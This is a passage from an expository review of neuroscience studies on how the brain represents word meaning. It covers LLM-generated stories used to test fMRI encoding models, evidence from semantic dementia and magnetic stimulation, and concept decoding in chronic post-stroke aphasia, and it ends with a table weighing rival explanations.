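An encoding model can be wrong about which topic a brain region responds to, so Antonello, Singh and colleagues used new text to test the topics they inferred from their models in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024). They fitted encoding models to three people's brain responses to 20 hours of stories, and found the short phrases for which each voxel's model predicted the most activity. A language model summarised those phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation", and then wrote stories with a paragraph on each topic. The same three people read the stories in the scanner.

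Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to the paragraph written for them than to the other paragraphs, compared with about half expected by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that the largest possible increase was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations for most voxels, so the descriptions capture only part of what the voxels respond to. Sound can't explain the effect, because the models were trained on speech and the test used print.

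This method can also separate topics that usually occur together. Three regions that respond to places initially responded to paragraphs written for the others. The researchers then wrote stories that mentioned either place names or directions, but not both. Place names selectively activated one region, the retrosplenial cortex. A second, the parahippocampal place area, unexpectedly responded selectively to descriptions of unappetising food. The text for the third region activated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* says that the method "teased the three apart", but the paper reports success with only two.

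The new paragraphs probably still differ in more than topic. Place names are proper nouns, while directions use many prepositions and adverbs. The researchers also found small prefrontal regions that responded to dialogue, and dialogue is full of words like "said" and "told". A response to these verbs would look the same as a response to the idea of people talking. The researchers control the text, so they could match the paragraphs for word frequency and part of speech, or write dialogue without verbs of speaking.

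The right level of generality for a description is also hard to choose. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think it more plausible that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A paragraph about a birthday would activate it in either case, but paragraphs about weddings and funerals could help decide between the two.

Microsoft Research describes the experiment as "a genuine causal test, not just a correlational one". The experiment shows that changing the text changes the brain activity, but not that another process in the brain uses that activity. Researchers would need evidence of what happens when the activity changes or stops to show that.

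### Damage and stimulation

Some of that evidence comes from brain damage. Semantic dementia mainly destroys tissue in the anterior temporal lobes, and people who have it lose knowledge of things whether doctors test them with words or pictures. They usually lose specific knowledge first, so a person may call a robin a "bird" and later only an "animal". Knowledge of hypernyms, at least the more general ones, can therefore survive after much of the rest of a word's meaning is lost.

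Magnetic stimulation can briefly disrupt the anterior temporal lobes in healthy people. Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2007), in *Anterior temporal lobes mediate semantic representation*, found that this slowed picture naming and word comprehension, but not equally demanding tasks that didn't depend on meaning.

These results suggest that people need the anterior temporal lobes to use what they know about things. Like the effects of destroying a pacemaker neuron, they don't show what information the activity carries, but decoding can. Hoffman and Tamm's finding that the ventral anterior temporal lobe distinguishes the two meanings of "bark" is more convincing because damage to the anterior temporal lobes impairs knowledge of meaning. The best evidence would come from a single experiment that decoded the two meanings from a region and then tested whether disrupting that region made people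 confuse them.

### Decoding concepts after a stroke

Aphasia raises the opposite possibility, that information remains in the brain but the person can't fully use it. In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) studied eight healthy adults and six people who had lived with aphasia for at least seven years. Participants looked at 57 pictures of things such as a cheetah, a carrot and a harp, and silently thought of features of each one.

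Swiderski and colleagues described each concept with people's ratings of 48 aspects of experience, such as its sensory and emotional qualities. They then tried to match pairs of concepts to their brain images. Mean accuracy was 71% for the people with aphasia and about 69% for the healthy adults. Decoding was above chance for every person with aphasia, but not for three of the healthy adults. The researchers conclude that the conceptual representations are at least partly intact and that the patients' difficulty may be in accessing them.

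The patients' test results make this plausible. They named an average of 135 of 174 pictures correctly, and one patient named only 89. They did much better when choosing which of two pictures goes with a third, averaging 94% correct. They could evidently still use much of what they knew about things, even when they couldn't find the words. This fits the theories that Frisby and colleagues call "grounded", in which a concept must activate other representations, including those of words, to retrieve what a person knows about it. A stroke could leave the concept intact but damage its connection to the word.

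The decoding result adds little to that argument, however, because accuracy didn't follow how well the patients did on tests. Decoding accuracy was 73% for the patient with the lowest score on the picture-matching test, 82%, and 70% for a patient with a perfect score. Across the six patients, accuracy had no significant relation to any measure of language or meaning, although six people are too few to rule one out. Across all 14 participants, it correlated at 0.84 with how consistent their brain images were from one run to another. The three healthy adults whose concepts the researchers couldn't decode presumably still knew those concepts, but they may have done the task inconsistently or thought of different features each time.

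It is also unclear how much conceptual information the decoder needed. The pictures came from six categories, such as animals, food and musical instruments, and 1,350 of the 1,596 possible pairs contained pictures from different categories. A decoder that recovered only the category would get all of those right and, by guessing, half of the other 246, for an accuracy of 92%. In a separate analysis of regions linked to meaning, similarities based on WordNet's hierarchy matched the brain activity poorly and the experience ratings matched it better, which suggests that hypernymy doesn't explain everything. Visual similarity may also have contributed. The researchers used an image-recognition network to correct for it, but they acknowledge that this can't remove all visual information, and many of the voxels they used were in areas that process vision.

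The study therefore shows that information about the pictures survives in the brain after a stroke, but not whether the patients use it. Comparing individual pictures could help settle this. If a patient can't name the harp but knows that it belongs with an orchestra, and decoding works as well for the harp as for pictures the patient can name, then the patient probably still has the concept and just can't retrieve the word. If decoding works equally well for things the patient can neither name nor match with anything related, the decoder has probably found information that the patient can't use.

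The table shows whether each kind of evidence rules out each rival explanation. "Partly" means that the evidence makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

| Evidence | Form | Frequency | Syntax | Hypernymy alone | Unused information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same story heard and read | Excluded | Partly | Partly | Open | Open |
| Translation equivalents | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open |
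| Homophones and ambiguous words | Excluded | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Same words in different roles | Partly: role goes with position | Excluded | Partly: the subject always performs the action | Excluded | Open |
| Text written to order | Excluded | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Damage and stimulation | Excluded if words and pictures are both affected | Open | Excluded if pictures are affected too | Partly | Excluded |
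| Decoding in aphasia | Partly: pictures also differ in appearance | Open | Excluded: pictures have no grammar | Partly | Open |
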